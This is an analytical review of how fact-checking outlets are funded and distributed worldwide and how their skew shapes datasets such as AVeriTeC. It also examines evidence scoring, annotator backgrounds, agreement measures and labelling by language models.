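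Meta began paying fact-checkers in December 2016. To receive this money, an outlet must be certified to an international standard by the IFCN or its European counterpart. The programme influences which claims outlets check, because it pays for checks of posts on Meta's platforms and has long exempted politicians' own posts. An outlet that wants to check a minister's speech usually needs other funding.

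Google and Facebook (now Meta) also encouraged fact-checking to spread after 2016 by offering grants and other incentives to new and existing outlets (Poynter, 2021). International agencies were growing too. AFP expanded its fact-checking rapidly from 2018, and by 2019 it had desks in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Poynter (2019) called this expansion a big factor in the world total's rise to 210. The census lists these desks as African and Asian projects, although a French agency runs them.

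In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The number of American projects fell from 65 to 61 over the year, but Africa, Asia, Europe and South America each lost a few too. Other cuts affected those regions more directly, especially the closure of USAID, the American government's foreign aid agency. Meta's programmes in many other countries were still running in June 2026, "at least for now", according to *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026).

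The number of projects understates the damage so far, because an outlet that dismisses half its staff still counts as one project. In the IFCN survey, 38.3% of organisations cut full-time staff in 2025. Outlets published about 38,000 articles with ClaimReview tags in the first five months of that year, down from 40,500 in the same months of 2024.

Many of the remaining outlets rely on funding from Meta, a US company. More than half of the outlets surveyed took part in Meta's fact-checking programme in 2025, and over a third of the participants who answered a question about their income received most of it from the programme. If Meta ended the programme worldwide, countries with few local donors would probably lose the most.

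Local funding also has risks. In South Korea, conservative politicians pressed the search company Naver to stop supporting SNU FactCheck, a project at Seoul National University. Naver withdrew its funding in 2023, and a climate foundation in the Netherlands then funded the project. Foreign money can therefore keep domestic fact-checking going when local politicians want to stop it.

### How often outlets check the same claim and agree

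Outlets rarely check the same claims. Of the 113,762 different claims in Altuncu and colleagues' dataset, only 2,977, or 2.6%, had verdicts from more than one outlet. Quelle and colleagues, who worked with 95 languages, found a higher share, 11.7%. A third of those repeated claims appeared in more than one language. Their main study period ran from March 2020 to March 2022, when many of the same pandemic rumours spread around the world. Both teams used software to match similar sentences, so their results depend on how similar two sentences had to be to count as a match. By either measure, when a model finds a fact-check of a claim, it is usually the only one available.

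When outlets check the same claim, they agree more often than not. Altuncu and colleagues summarise three comparisons, including one in which PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed on 49 of the 77 claims they had both checked (64%). In another, five Brazilian outlets agreed on 97 of 142 overlapping fact-checks during the 2022 elections (68%).

The third comparison, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), covered 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The two outlets gave different verdicts on 228 of them (30%), but only one real conflict remained after the researchers allowed for differences between the rating scales. Much of the disagreement in the other studies may have the same cause, with one outlet choosing "false" where another chose "mostly false".

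These results provide little evidence about whether fact-checkers in different regions agree. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose outlets that mainly covered similar subjects, such as American news, and the Brazilian study covered only one country. Fact-checkers in Delhi and Islamabad might well disagree more about claims on Kashmir than two American outlets do about claims on taxes.

Outlets also choose which claims to check, and probably avoid many they cannot settle. Wack and Warren describe a study in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts that X users had sent to AI assistants, and agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time. The high agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact may therefore depend partly on which claims they choose to check.

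### Too few checks, or checks from outside

Models may lack local perspectives on a region when it has too few fact-checks, or when it has plenty but outsiders wrote them. Fixing the first problem requires checking more claims, while fixing the second may require adding local sources to the fact-checks a system already has.

Community Notes on X, in which users write short corrections to posts and link to their sources, give some idea of how often people rely on fact-checks from elsewhere. Stewart and colleagues studied 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025. Among notes in languages other than English that cited a certified fact-checker, 30.6% linked to at least one outlet that publishes mainly in another language. The share that linked to an article in another language is probably somewhat lower, because some of these outlets also publish in the language of the note.

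Among notes that cited a certified fact-checker, 93.7% of those in Indonesian used an Indonesian-language outlet, but only 23.9% of those in Italian used an Italian-language one. Italian had more tagged fact-checks than German or Turkish, so reliance on foreign outlets does not always mean that local fact-checks are scarce.

An outlet's location also doesn't reliably show whether its staff are outsiders. Fact-Nameh covers Iran from Canada, and the Belarusian Investigative Center works from the Czech Republic. Their staff left because checking claims at home was dangerous. They may know Iranian or Belarusian politics far better than a foreign correspondent in Tehran or Minsk, although they cannot easily visit a hospital or get a document from a ministry. The lab seems to list such outlets under the countries they cover, so a country with an outlet on the map may have no fact-checkers working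 openly inside it.

Fact-checkers can argue that their location matters less than these maps suggest, because they follow common rules. The IFCN's code requires nonpartisanship, disclosure of funding and methods, and enough documentation for others to repeat the work. Independent assessors examine each applicant. In the 2025 survey, 81% of outlets worked with other fact-checkers and 77.4% belonged to a regional network. Fact-checkers in the Arab world, where repression is severe, share resources and have developed a chatbot that verifies claims. International desks can also add local knowledge. For example, an AFP journalist in Nairobi can call a Kenyan ministry or read a Swahili post.

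This reply is more convincing for research and verdicts than for the choice of claims. If an outlet links to its sources, a reader in another country can check whether they support the conclusion. The code can also require an outlet to treat political parties evenly, but it can't protect a Cameroonian who investigates the president, and an editor in Paris or Hong Kong can't use it to work out which Sri Lankan rumours matter most.

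Counting each international desk as a separate outlet also overstates the variety among fact-checkers. AFP's sites, for example, all belong to one agency, and editors in Hong Kong coordinate its fact-checkers across Asia.

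## AVeriTeC: how the outlets' distribution carries into a dataset

AVeriTeC is a useful case because its creators published tables of the outlets behind its claims and the places the claims concern. Its 4,568 claims come from English-language articles on 50 fact-checking websites. The claims that researchers use to train or test systems on AVeriTeC therefore depend on where those outlets work and what they choose to check.

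### From 8,000 articles to 4,568 claims

Schlichtkrull and colleagues began with 8,000 English articles from Google's fact-check search service, which relies on ClaimReview tags, so outlets that did not tag their work were excluded. The claims date from 2020 and 2021. Because fact-checkers write mostly about false claims, the researchers kept every claim rated true and took a random sample of the rest. This probably raised the share of claims from outlets that regularly publish "true" verdicts, such as Africa Check and PolitiFact, relative to outlets that mostly debunk rumours.

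The researchers removed 537 duplicates and 802 articles that were dead or behind a paywall. An annotator extracted the main claims from each remaining article, recorded the speaker, date and most relevant location, and added missing context. For example, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" became a claim about Nigeria. The researchers dropped predictions, opinions, and claims that depended on an image or video. The last exclusion may be large, since Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, cite an estimate that about 80% of online claims combine text with images or other media. It probably matters most where rumours spread as photos and videos in messaging apps.

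A second annotator read the outlet's article, wrote questions that would test the claim, answered them from web pages, and chose a verdict. A third gave a verdict after seeing only the claim, its metadata, and the questions and answers, not the outlet's verdict or the second annotator's. If the two annotators' verdicts differed, two more annotators repeated both steps, and if the new verdicts also differed, the researchers discarded the claim. About a quarter of the claims in the finished dataset went through the second round.

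To test the procedure, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had new annotators redo 100 claims. Agreement on the verdicts was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for this kind of task. But the discarding rule also removes claims that careful people read differently. Some of those were presumably just badly worded, but others may have been real disputes, which would be the most useful claims for a study of perspectives.

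The outlet supplied sources and definitions as well as the claim. The second annotator looked first at the documents the outlet had linked to, and searched the web only if those did not answer the question. The guidelines also told annotators to follow the outlet's judgement on contested definitions. Checking whether somebody is Canadian, for example, depends on what being Canadian means, and the Canadian government counts some First Nations people as Canadian who do not use that label for themselves. Annotators could add questions if they found the outlet's approach incomplete.

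### Which outlets and countries supply the claims

Africa Check, based in South Africa, supplied 15.4% of the claims, and PolitiFact supplied 15.3%. With Lead Stories (9.6%), Full Fact (6.8%) and AFP (6.2%), five outlets account for more than half of the dataset. The "50 organisations" are 50 web addresses. NewsMobile, an Indian outlet, appears twice, and several others have separate entries for sub-sites. Twelve of the addresses supplied about five claims each.

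Outlets based in the United States supplied about 43% of the claims, those in Africa 19%, those in India 15% and those in Britain 8%. None of the 50 addresses belongs to an outlet in Latin America.

The restriction to English can account for most of the American share. American projects were 18% of the world's total in the Duke Reporters' Lab's 2021 census, but if all of them used English, they made up 42% of English-language projects, almost exactly the American share of AVeriTeC. The close match is partly luck, since some outlets publish far more than others and 2020 was an American presidential election year. Still, the language filter alone more than doubles the American share of eligible outlets before anyone selects a claim.

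A representation ratio compares a country's share of the claims with its share of the world's population:

R = (claims about the country / 4,067) / (country's population / 8,160 million)

A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. The first denominator, 4,067, is the number of claims with a location, since annotators gave none for the other 501. The populations are rounded United Nations estimates for 2024.

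| Country | Claims | Share of located claims | Share of world population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,937 | 47.63% | 4.23% | 11 |
| Kenya | 293 | 7.20% | 0.69% | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 305 | 7.50% | 0.85% | 8.9 |
| South Africa | 191 | 4.70% | 0.78% | 6.0 |
| Nigeria | 280 | 6.88% | 2.86% | 2.4 |
| India | 536 | 13.18% | 17.78% | 0.74 |
| France | 12 | 0.30% | 0.82% | 0.36 |
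| Germany | 8 | 0.20% | 1.04% | 0.19 |
| China | 55 | 1.35% | 17.39% | 0.08 |
| Brazil | 6 | 0.15% | 2.60% | 0.06 |

Including the 501 claims without a location in the denominator would lower every ratio by 11% without changing their order. Per person, the United States has about 200 times as many claims as Brazil.

The bias favours places that English-language fact-checkers cover, rather than the West as a whole. These fact-checkers cover Kenya and Nigeria much more than Germany. Kenya's ratio is nearly as high as that of the United States and more than fifty times Germany's. The five European Union members in the location table (Ireland, France, Italy, Germany and Poland) have 52 claims between them. The table leaves out countries with fewer than five claims, which together account for 84. Even if all 84 concerned EU members, the EU would have fewer than half as many claims as Kenya.

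Continental totals can hide uneven coverage between countries. The five African countries in the table account for 788 claims, or 19% of those with a location, which matches Africa's share of the world's population. But 97% of those 788 claims concern Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Egypt, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each have more than 100 million people and fewer than five claims. Senegal is also missing from the table, although Africa Check has an office in Dakar that publishes in French.

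Low ratios have different causes in different countries. Brazil has many fact-checkers, but they write in Portuguese, so AVeriTeC could include their work simply by accepting Portuguese articles. Accepting Chinese articles might add less, because the Chinese state restricts independent journalism.

A claim's location also doesn't show who checked it. The dataset has 93 claims about China and Russia but no outlet from mainland China or Russia. About 90 of its claims come from Polygraph.info, a site set up by Voice of America, the American government's broadcaster, to check mainly Russian and Chinese statements. Some of the coverage of those two countries therefore probably reflects what Voice of America thought worth rebutting. The individual verdicts may well be correct, but the Chinese claims in a system's training data would mostly be ones that foreigners set out to refute.

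### The evidence pages and the annotators

The annotators took their answers from 2,989 web domains. Twitter, typically used for announcements by public officials, was the most common at 3%, followed by Africa Check at 2.5%. The American health agency CDC, Wikipedia, the World Health Organization and *The New York Times* each supplied between 1% and 1.5%.

Africa Check ranks high even though the guidelines told annotators not to use fact-checking sites as evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues explain that annotators followed Africa Check's frequent links to its own earlier articles. They estimate that about 6% of answers in the 500 development claims come from a fact-checking site. For some African claims, then, the gold evidence is an earlier article by the same outlet rather than an independent record.

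The ten domains that the researchers name account for less than 14% of the evidence, so their list doesn't show much about which countries the rest comes from. But every answer links to its source, so somebody could sort the links by country, much as Kerche and colleagues sorted Latin American search results, and check whether the evidence on the Kenyan claims comes from Kenyan pages. The language of the evidence is harder to judge from the rules alone, because annotators could set the search tool to a particular country but wrote their questions and answers in English.

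The search tool also flagged known sources of misinformation and satire. It used three combined lists, from an American university library, the American outlet FactCheck.org and the English Wikipedia, so it probably covered American hoax sites better than Nigerian or Indian ones. Annotators could still use flagged pages, and 85 answers rely on one, sometimes because a claim's origin on a hoax site is evidence against it.

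Appen, the Australian company that supplied the 25 annotators, told the researchers the annotators' average age (42) and gender split (64% women) but not their nationalities or locations. Annotators' backgrounds can affect their labels, but without this information nobody can test for that effect here, or tell whether anyone who judged the Kenyan claims had ever been to Kenya. The guidelines briefly acknowledge the problem, noting that Europeans may know European geography better than Americans do and asking annotators to write down questions even when the answers seem obvious to them.

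### How scoring can penalise a valid local source

A system tested on AVeriTeC gets credit for a correct verdict only if its evidence resembles the gold evidence. The original score pairs each gold question and answer with at most one of the system's, chooses the pairing with the greatest total similarity, and takes the average:

u = (1/|Y|) max Σ f(ŷ, y) X(ŷ, y)

Here Y is the set of gold pairs, *f* is the similarity between a system's pair ŷ and a gold pair y, and X is 1 if the two are matched and 0 if they are not. The similarity measure, METEOR, mainly counts shared words. If u is below 0.25, the system scores zero for that claim, even if its verdict is correct.

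Suppose the gold evidence for a claim about Kenyan fuel prices has two answers, one from a news agency and one from an international database. A system finds the news report but takes its second answer from a notice by Kenya's energy regulator. If the similarities to the gold answers are 0.40 and 0.05, the average is 0.225 and the system fails, although the regulator's notice may be the better source. An answer quoted in Swahili would share even fewer words with the English gold answer.

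Human annotators also scored below the cut-off that Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommend for systems. When the researchers compared the evidence that two sets of annotators had collected for the same 100 claims, the average score was 0.22. Scores were often low because annotators had reached the same verdict from different sources or worded equivalent answers differently. For a claim about alcohol in South Africa, one annotator might record that the country ranked ninth out of 53 in Africa and another that the average person drank 7.1 litres.

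The AVeriTeC paper acknowledges this penalty and suggests two remedies. People could judge whether a system's evidence is sufficient, as the third annotator did when the dataset was built. Alternatively, each claim could have several sets of gold evidence, and systems could be scored against the closest set. The second remedy would help local sources only if one of those sets came from someone who knew those sources.

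Neither remedy helps if the gold verdict depends on what was available in English, as with the claim about the Indian internet shutdown. If a system searched in Hindi and found a clear denial, its answer of "refuted" would be scored as an error because the gold verdict is "not enough evidence".

### What the later shared tasks changed

AVeriTeC became the basis for a series of shared tasks, competitions in which research teams test their systems on the same hidden claims. For the first, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added 1,215 claims from the same source as the original dataset, the latest from August 2023. It also provided a "knowledge store" for each claim, a ready-made collection averaging 955 web documents, so that teams would not have to pay for searches.

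To build the store, the organisers had ChatGPT write search queries from the claim and from the gold questions and answers. They kept the first page of Google's results for each query and added the gold documents. A Kenyan regulator's notice would therefore be in the store only if an annotator had used it or Google ranked it highly for one of these queries. The most common domains were an American biomedical library, Wikipedia, Quora, *The New York Times* and CNN. The organisers say relying on the store makes it harder to find alternative evidence, but 13 of the 16 teams that described their systems used it.

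They also asked participating teams to rate a sample of the evidence by hand. On five-point scales, raters gave 71% of it one of the top two scores for relevance to the claim, but gave 36% one of the bottom two for covering the gold evidence. Much of the useful evidence apparently differed from what the annotators had found. The automatic score had almost no correlation with either rating (0.008 and 0.005). In one case, a system scored well for evidence whose numbers contradicted the gold evidence, because the wording was similar. The sample had only 278 items and the raters were competitors, but these limitations are unlikely to explain correlations so close to zero.

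Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) collected another 1,000 claims from ClaimReview for the next round, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, and required every team to use a knowledge store. They replaced word matching with part of *Ev2R*, a newer method from Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024). A language model splits the gold evidence and the system's evidence into separate facts and checks which facts in each set the other set supports. Recall is the share of gold facts that the system's evidence supports, and precision is the share of the system's facts that the gold evidence supports.

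The full Ev2R score combines these with a second test:

score = ½ F₁ + ½ P

F₁ combines precision and recall, and P is the probability that a separate model gives to the correct verdict after reading the system's evidence. The score includes P because, as Akhtar and colleagues say, F₁ may underrate evidence that is correct but different from the gold evidence. With the full score, the Kenyan regulator's notice could receive up to half the marks for leading to the right verdict.

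The organisers used only recall in the 2025 task to avoid penalising systems for adding useful background. The metric also ignores differences in wording, which is an improvement. But a system that proves the same point with different facts still gets no credit for them.

The choice of score had a large effect on the results. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), which describes the winning system, reprints the leaderboard with both scores. Among the five systems it lists, the one with the highest old score (0.49) had the lowest new score (0.20), while the winner rose from fourth to first. A team that had tuned its system to the old score would have been optimising for a measure the organisers later dropped.

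For the 2026 task, Cao and colleagues moved to 1,297 claims that combine text and images, a kind of claim that AVeriTeC had excluded. The scoring still measures recall of the gold evidence, and a system must reach 0.3 before its verdict counts.

### Translation adds a language but not sources

A Portuguese translation of AVeriTeC would contain 4,568 claims, six of them about Brazil. The outlets, linked documents and verdicts would stay the same. The translation could test whether a model reads Portuguese as well as it reads English, but not whether it can find or weigh Brazilian evidence.

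The Preethi dataset, in English and the southern Indian language Telugu, has a milder form of this limitation. Chikkala, Vykopal and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu*, took 5,006 English claims, mostly from an Indian news dataset and fact-checking sites, and added questions and answers in AVeriTeC's style. They translated everything into Telugu with Google Translate, and three native speakers made 31,465 corrections. The subject matter is Indian, so the dataset is much more relevant to its users than a translated AVeriTeC would be, but it would still lack any false rumour that only Telugu outlets had checked.

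Preethi can measure how well models read Telugu. Without documents, Llama 3 70B scored 80 out of 100 on the English claims and 43 on the Telugu ones. With text from the linked pages, it scored 86 and 80, which narrowed the gap from 37 points to 6.

Translation can also come after local outlets have supplied the claims and evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) used 190 claims in each of four European languages. The evidence came from fact-checkers' articles, after a language model had removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, correctly rejected 18% of the false claims in Romanian and 51% after the claims were machine-translated into English. For Greek, the figure rose from 25% to 64%, compared with 80% for the English claims. These percentages are a poor guide to current systems, since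 another small model gained much less and only false claims counted, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches in a dataset of more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Wolof. For the health half, annotators wrote 848 claims in English from 93 World Health Organization pages, and translators put them into the African languages, so Hausa and Zulu speakers get the same claims with the same evidence. This makes sense for malaria, where the facts do not depend on the language, but it adds no African sources.

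For the other half, on culture and news, native speakers wrote claims directly from Wikipedia and news articles in their own languages, on subjects such as local food, politicians and festivals. This brings in pages that an English dataset would miss. But the news articles come from XL-Sum, a collection of BBC stories, so a claim in Hausa may rest on a Hausa article from a British broadcaster.

*Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) describes French and German datasets that draw on fact-checkers working in those languages. The French dataset has 5,170 claims, more than AVeriTeC, and nearly all of them come from articles that AVeriTeC's language filter would have excluded. But AFP's French service supplied 41% of the claims and the broadcaster TF1 another 20%, so two Paris newsrooms account for a larger share of the French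 dataset than Africa Check, PolitiFact and Lead Stories together do of AVeriTeC.

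## How annotators' backgrounds affect evidence and verdicts

An annotator who checks a claim for a dataset decides what to search for, which results to trust, and which verdict the evidence supports. Their language, local knowledge and politics can affect all three decisions. Where AVeriTeC's annotators lived is unknown, so evidence of these effects has to come from other studies.

An ideal test would give the same claims to annotators in several countries and let them search the web. Most researchers have tested only part of this. Some had American liberals and conservatives check the same articles, some had people in different countries judge headlines without searching, and others studied related tasks such as judging whether a remark is offensive.

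### What to search for

Annotators can search only in languages they can write, and they search better if they know the local terms. South Africans call planned power cuts "load-shedding". A local annotator would search for that word and probably find notices from the national electricity company, while an outsider who searches for "South Africa blackouts" may find mostly foreign news reports. *Autonomation, Not Automation* (2022), a study of European fact-checkers' work, notes that tracing how a claim developed from its origin is especially hard in foreign languages.

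Political views can also affect how people word their searches. *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024) describes a study that asked Dutch internet users what they would type to learn about immigration. People with more positive attitudes towards immigration were more likely to suggest queries with a humanitarian framing. The participants were not annotators checking a claim, and other studies of search wording have had less clear results.

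The wording of a search query matters because people rarely look far down the results. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) had about 600 American workers check 120 statements by American politicians and 60 by Australian politicians. Workers had to support each judgement with a web page, and none looked beyond the first ten results. An outsider will therefore probably miss a local source that ranks eleventh for their query.

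### Which source to trust

Wikipedia's editors publish ratings of sources they often argue about, and each language edition can keep its own list. Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023) compared four of these lists in *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*. The English list rated 1,156 web domains. It included 9 of the 60 domains on the Russian list, 37 of the 211 on the Chinese list and 28 of the 51 on the Swedish list.

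A small overlap mostly means that editors have discussed different sites, but they also disagree about some. English editors have blacklisted lenta.ru, a Russian online newspaper that Russian articles often cite. They also consider huanqiu.com, a tabloid under the Chinese Communist Party, untrustworthy, but Chinese articles often cite it. The English editors may be right about both sites, but an annotator who follows their list will lose routine Russian and Chinese reporting along with the propaganda, and may find no other source for a minor local event.

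People also judge credibility by different standards. Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, had 49 students, 26 freelance workers, three journalists and three climate scientists rate the same 50 articles about climate and the environment. The journalists emphasised the outlet's reputation, while the scientists emphasised the accuracy of the article and its evidence. The average of 15 students' or freelancers' ratings correlated at about 0.9 with the journalists' ratings but only 0.7 with the scientists' (1 would be a perfect match).

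These correlations are rough because there were only three experts of each kind. Still, annotators who rely on reputation will have difficulty judging outlets they have never heard of. An annotator in Ohio may be equally unfamiliar with a respected Nairobi newspaper and a Kenyan hoax site.

### Which verdict to give

The largest cross-country comparison is *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, by Arechar, Allen and colleagues. In it, 8,527 social media users each rated the accuracy of 10 true and 10 false COVID-19 headlines from a common set of 45. Participants in India believed the false headlines more than twice as much as participants in the United Kingdom did, while belief in the true ones varied much less. In *Examining the association between social media fatigue, cognitive ability, narcissism and misinformation*, a survey of about 8,000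 people in eight countries, respondents in Singapore rated COVID-19 misinformation as less accurate than respondents in any of the other seven countries did.

However, people in different countries mostly ranked the headlines in a similar order. When Arechar and colleagues averaged 15 ratings per headline within each country, a true headline scored higher than a false one more than 90% of the time in almost every country. Countries differed mainly in how readily people believed the headlines. This matters for datasets with fixed labels, because two pools of annotators can rank claims identically and still draw the line between "supported" and "refuted" in different places. The researchers chose clearly true or false headlines on a worldwide subject, so the results provide little evidence about disputes in which each country has its own account.

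Local knowledge did not consistently help people judge South African news in a small study. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, asked 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries to rate ten real articles and ten fake versions written by GPT-4o on a scale from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The South Africans rated the real articles more accurately than the other participants did, but the fake ones less accurately.

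The published deviations imply that South Africans gave the real articles an average of 3.41 and the fake ones 3.49, while the other participants gave them 2.92 and 3.19. Neither group could tell real articles from fake ones, and the South Africans trusted both kinds more. South Africans relied more on their knowledge of the subject, while the others relied more on grammar and structure. Participants did not have to search for evidence, which is where local knowledge would probably help most.

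Political differences also affect verdicts within one country. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) cites research in which workers judged statements from their own party more leniently. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021), 18 American liberals and 18 American conservatives rated how misleading each of 368 articles was. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.82 when they only read the articles, 0.88 when each person also searched for evidence, and 0.90 when they reviewed links that others had found.

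Searching reduced the political gap, which is encouraging for datasets like AVeriTeC that require it. Some gap remained, since the judgments of political groups who had searched were less correlated than those of two random groups of 18 searchers, which had a correlation of 0.94. Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining difference came from political bias or from differences in skill. Their participants also shared a country and a language, and annotators from two countries in conflict might differ much more.

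### Evidence from related tasks

The best-known study of annotators' nationality, *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), collected 16,299 labels from 1,096 volunteers in 87 countries. The labels covered 300 examples from a dataset about acceptable behaviour and 300 from one about hate speech. The researchers compared each demographic group's average judgements with the datasets' original labels and with the answers of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

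The table shows some of the results for acceptable behaviour, by the group of countries where volunteers had lived longest. The agreement scores measure how much members of each group agreed with one another, where 0 means no more than expected by chance.

| Country group | Labels | Agreement within the group | Correlation with the dataset | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
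| Confucian (East Asian) | 528 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic | 316 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The dataset and GPT-4 matched volunteers from English-speaking countries much better than Latin American ones. Part of this gap may be noise, because averages of fewer labels are noisier. English-speaking countries supplied about 28 labels per example and Latin America less than one. But noise can't explain the whole gap, because the Baltic group had even fewer labels and a correlation of 0.73. The researchers also chose examples likely to divide people, so the results probably overstate disagreement about ordinary cases. The study cannot show how much nationality affects fact-checking, where annotators can look up an answer.

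### Why high agreement does not show neutrality

Dataset makers usually report how often their annotators agree, and readers may take a high score as a sign that the labels are unbiased. Resnick and colleagues offer a simple model that shows why this is a mistake:

judgement = truth + group offset + individual noise

The group offset is the average error that members of a group share, and the noise is the variation among them. Averaging judgments from more members of the same group reduces the noise but not the offset.

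Suppose two countries claim the same border region, and a dataset has 20 claims about it. Pool A consists of two annotators from one country, and pool B of two from the other. Twelve claims concern matters such as population or rainfall. The other eight depend on whose land records count, and each pool trusts its own country's. Every annotator marks ten claims as supported and ten as refuted. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement score, compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that chance would produce:

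κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

| Annotators compared | Claims with the same verdict | pₒ | pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from pool A | 18 of 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Two from pool B | 18 of 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| One from each pool | 12 of 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If one team hired only pool A and another hired only pool B, each would report a kappa of 0.8, but their datasets would contradict each other on many of the disputed claims. The teams would find these contradictions only by comparing labels between the pools.

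Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In Roitero and colleagues' study, workers' agreement on a similar scale was 0.07 to 0.13, even though all of them were American. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by ambiguous claims, by lasting differences between people (such as medical training), and by temporary lapses (from tiredness, for example). To separate the last two, researchers need the same people to label the same claims more than once. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) adds that scores like kappa can be misleadingly low for rare labels. If two annotators each give a rare verdict to 5 of 100 claims and choose the same claim in 2 cases, they agree on 94 claims but have a kappa of only 0.37.

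One response is to require agreement between groups that usually disagree. X does this with Community Notes, which users write and rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares this rule with an earlier one, under which a large enough majority could decide on a note even if it came entirely from one political camp. The newer rule prevents that but leaves more notes undecided.

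This works only for divisions that the system measures. X's software places every rater on a single line, which roughly matches left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left and right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division over institutions, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, but the software records them as generally less helpful without recording that one group found them helpful. Similarly, a panel with equal numbers of American liberals and conservatives could include no one who knows how Indians and Pakistanis differ over Kashmir.

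### Two routes from labels to models

Labels can change what a model writes if developers use them for training or include them as examples in a prompt. In *ComPO* (2024), researchers trained a model on the preferences of different Reddit communities so that it could adapt its answers to each one. When they told the model to write for the wrong community, an automated judge rated the answers lower. Labels about sources can have a similar effect. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) describes a system that learns to predict how reliable sources are across many language editions, using the English edition's ratings as the correct answers. English-speaking editors' opinions of a Russian newspaper can therefore influence how the system rates it in an edition they have never worked on.

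If researchers use labels only for scoring, the choice of annotators doesn't change the model's answers but may raise or lower its score. A model that gave the same verdicts as one annotator from pool B would score 60% against pool A's labels and at least 90% against pool B's.

*ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset about toxic language, illustrates the use of labels for both testing and training. Its labels come from Americans inside and outside the groups that the remarks concern. Existing moderation tools from OpenAI and others missed many of the remarks labeled toxic. Models that the researchers trained on the labels did better on the same dataset, as one would expect. In practice, the two uses often overlap. If a developer tests five versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, the test labels have influenced what users read, even though no model trained on them. Crossed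 experiments, which change the labels and the model separately, can show which use caused a difference.

### When language models do the labelling

Researchers increasingly have language models assign labels. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) used them to identify which comments on X were checking facts. When a model labeled the same comments twice, the kappa between its two sets of labels averaged 0.88. Agreement among four models from different companies was 0.64, while agreement among trained students was 0.43 on their first 100 comments. The researchers then had one model, Claude 4.5, label 50,000 comments.

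The models were more consistent than the students, but the border example applies to them too. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so they may share a bias, just as annotators from one country do. If one model labels the whole dataset, any bias it has will affect the labels in the same direction throughout.

In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) built a fact-checking dataset from Community Notes that raters had found helpful. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to turn posts and notes into 15,992 separate claims in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese, and to label each claim true or false according to the note. In a sample of 361 claims, the labels matched the researchers' own fact-checks 90.3% of the time. Some of the mismatches involved contested framings, such as the status of Kashmir, where the note and the checker had reasonably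 taken different views, but the dataset's true-or-false labels can't record this kind of disagreement.

The researchers also compared the sources note writers cited with those cited by three models checking the same claims on the web. On a scale where 1 is a complete match, the overlap in web domains was 0.62 for xAI's Grok-4.3, 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 0.04 for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. In English, note writers often used government sites, established news outlets and Wikipedia, while Gemini's links led mainly to Google search pages, YouTube and Reddit.

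These numbers partly reflect how the models report their sources. Grok gave about 22 links per claim and GPT-5-nano about one, so Grok had many more chances to match. A link to a Google search page does not show which result Gemini used. GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash are small models from 2025, so newer systems may behave differently.

Singh and colleagues then gave the models the links from the notes. Grok's overlap rose to 0.94 and GPT-5-nano's to 0.56, and their scores for correct verdicts rose by 2.0 and 1.5 points out of 100. Gemini did not use most of the suggested sites, and its score did not improve. The researchers conclude that models check claims better when they use sources that people have found helpful. This is plausible, but the test is partly circular, because the "correct" verdicts come from the same notes as the links. A model that reads a note's sources is more likely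 to reach the note's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is right.

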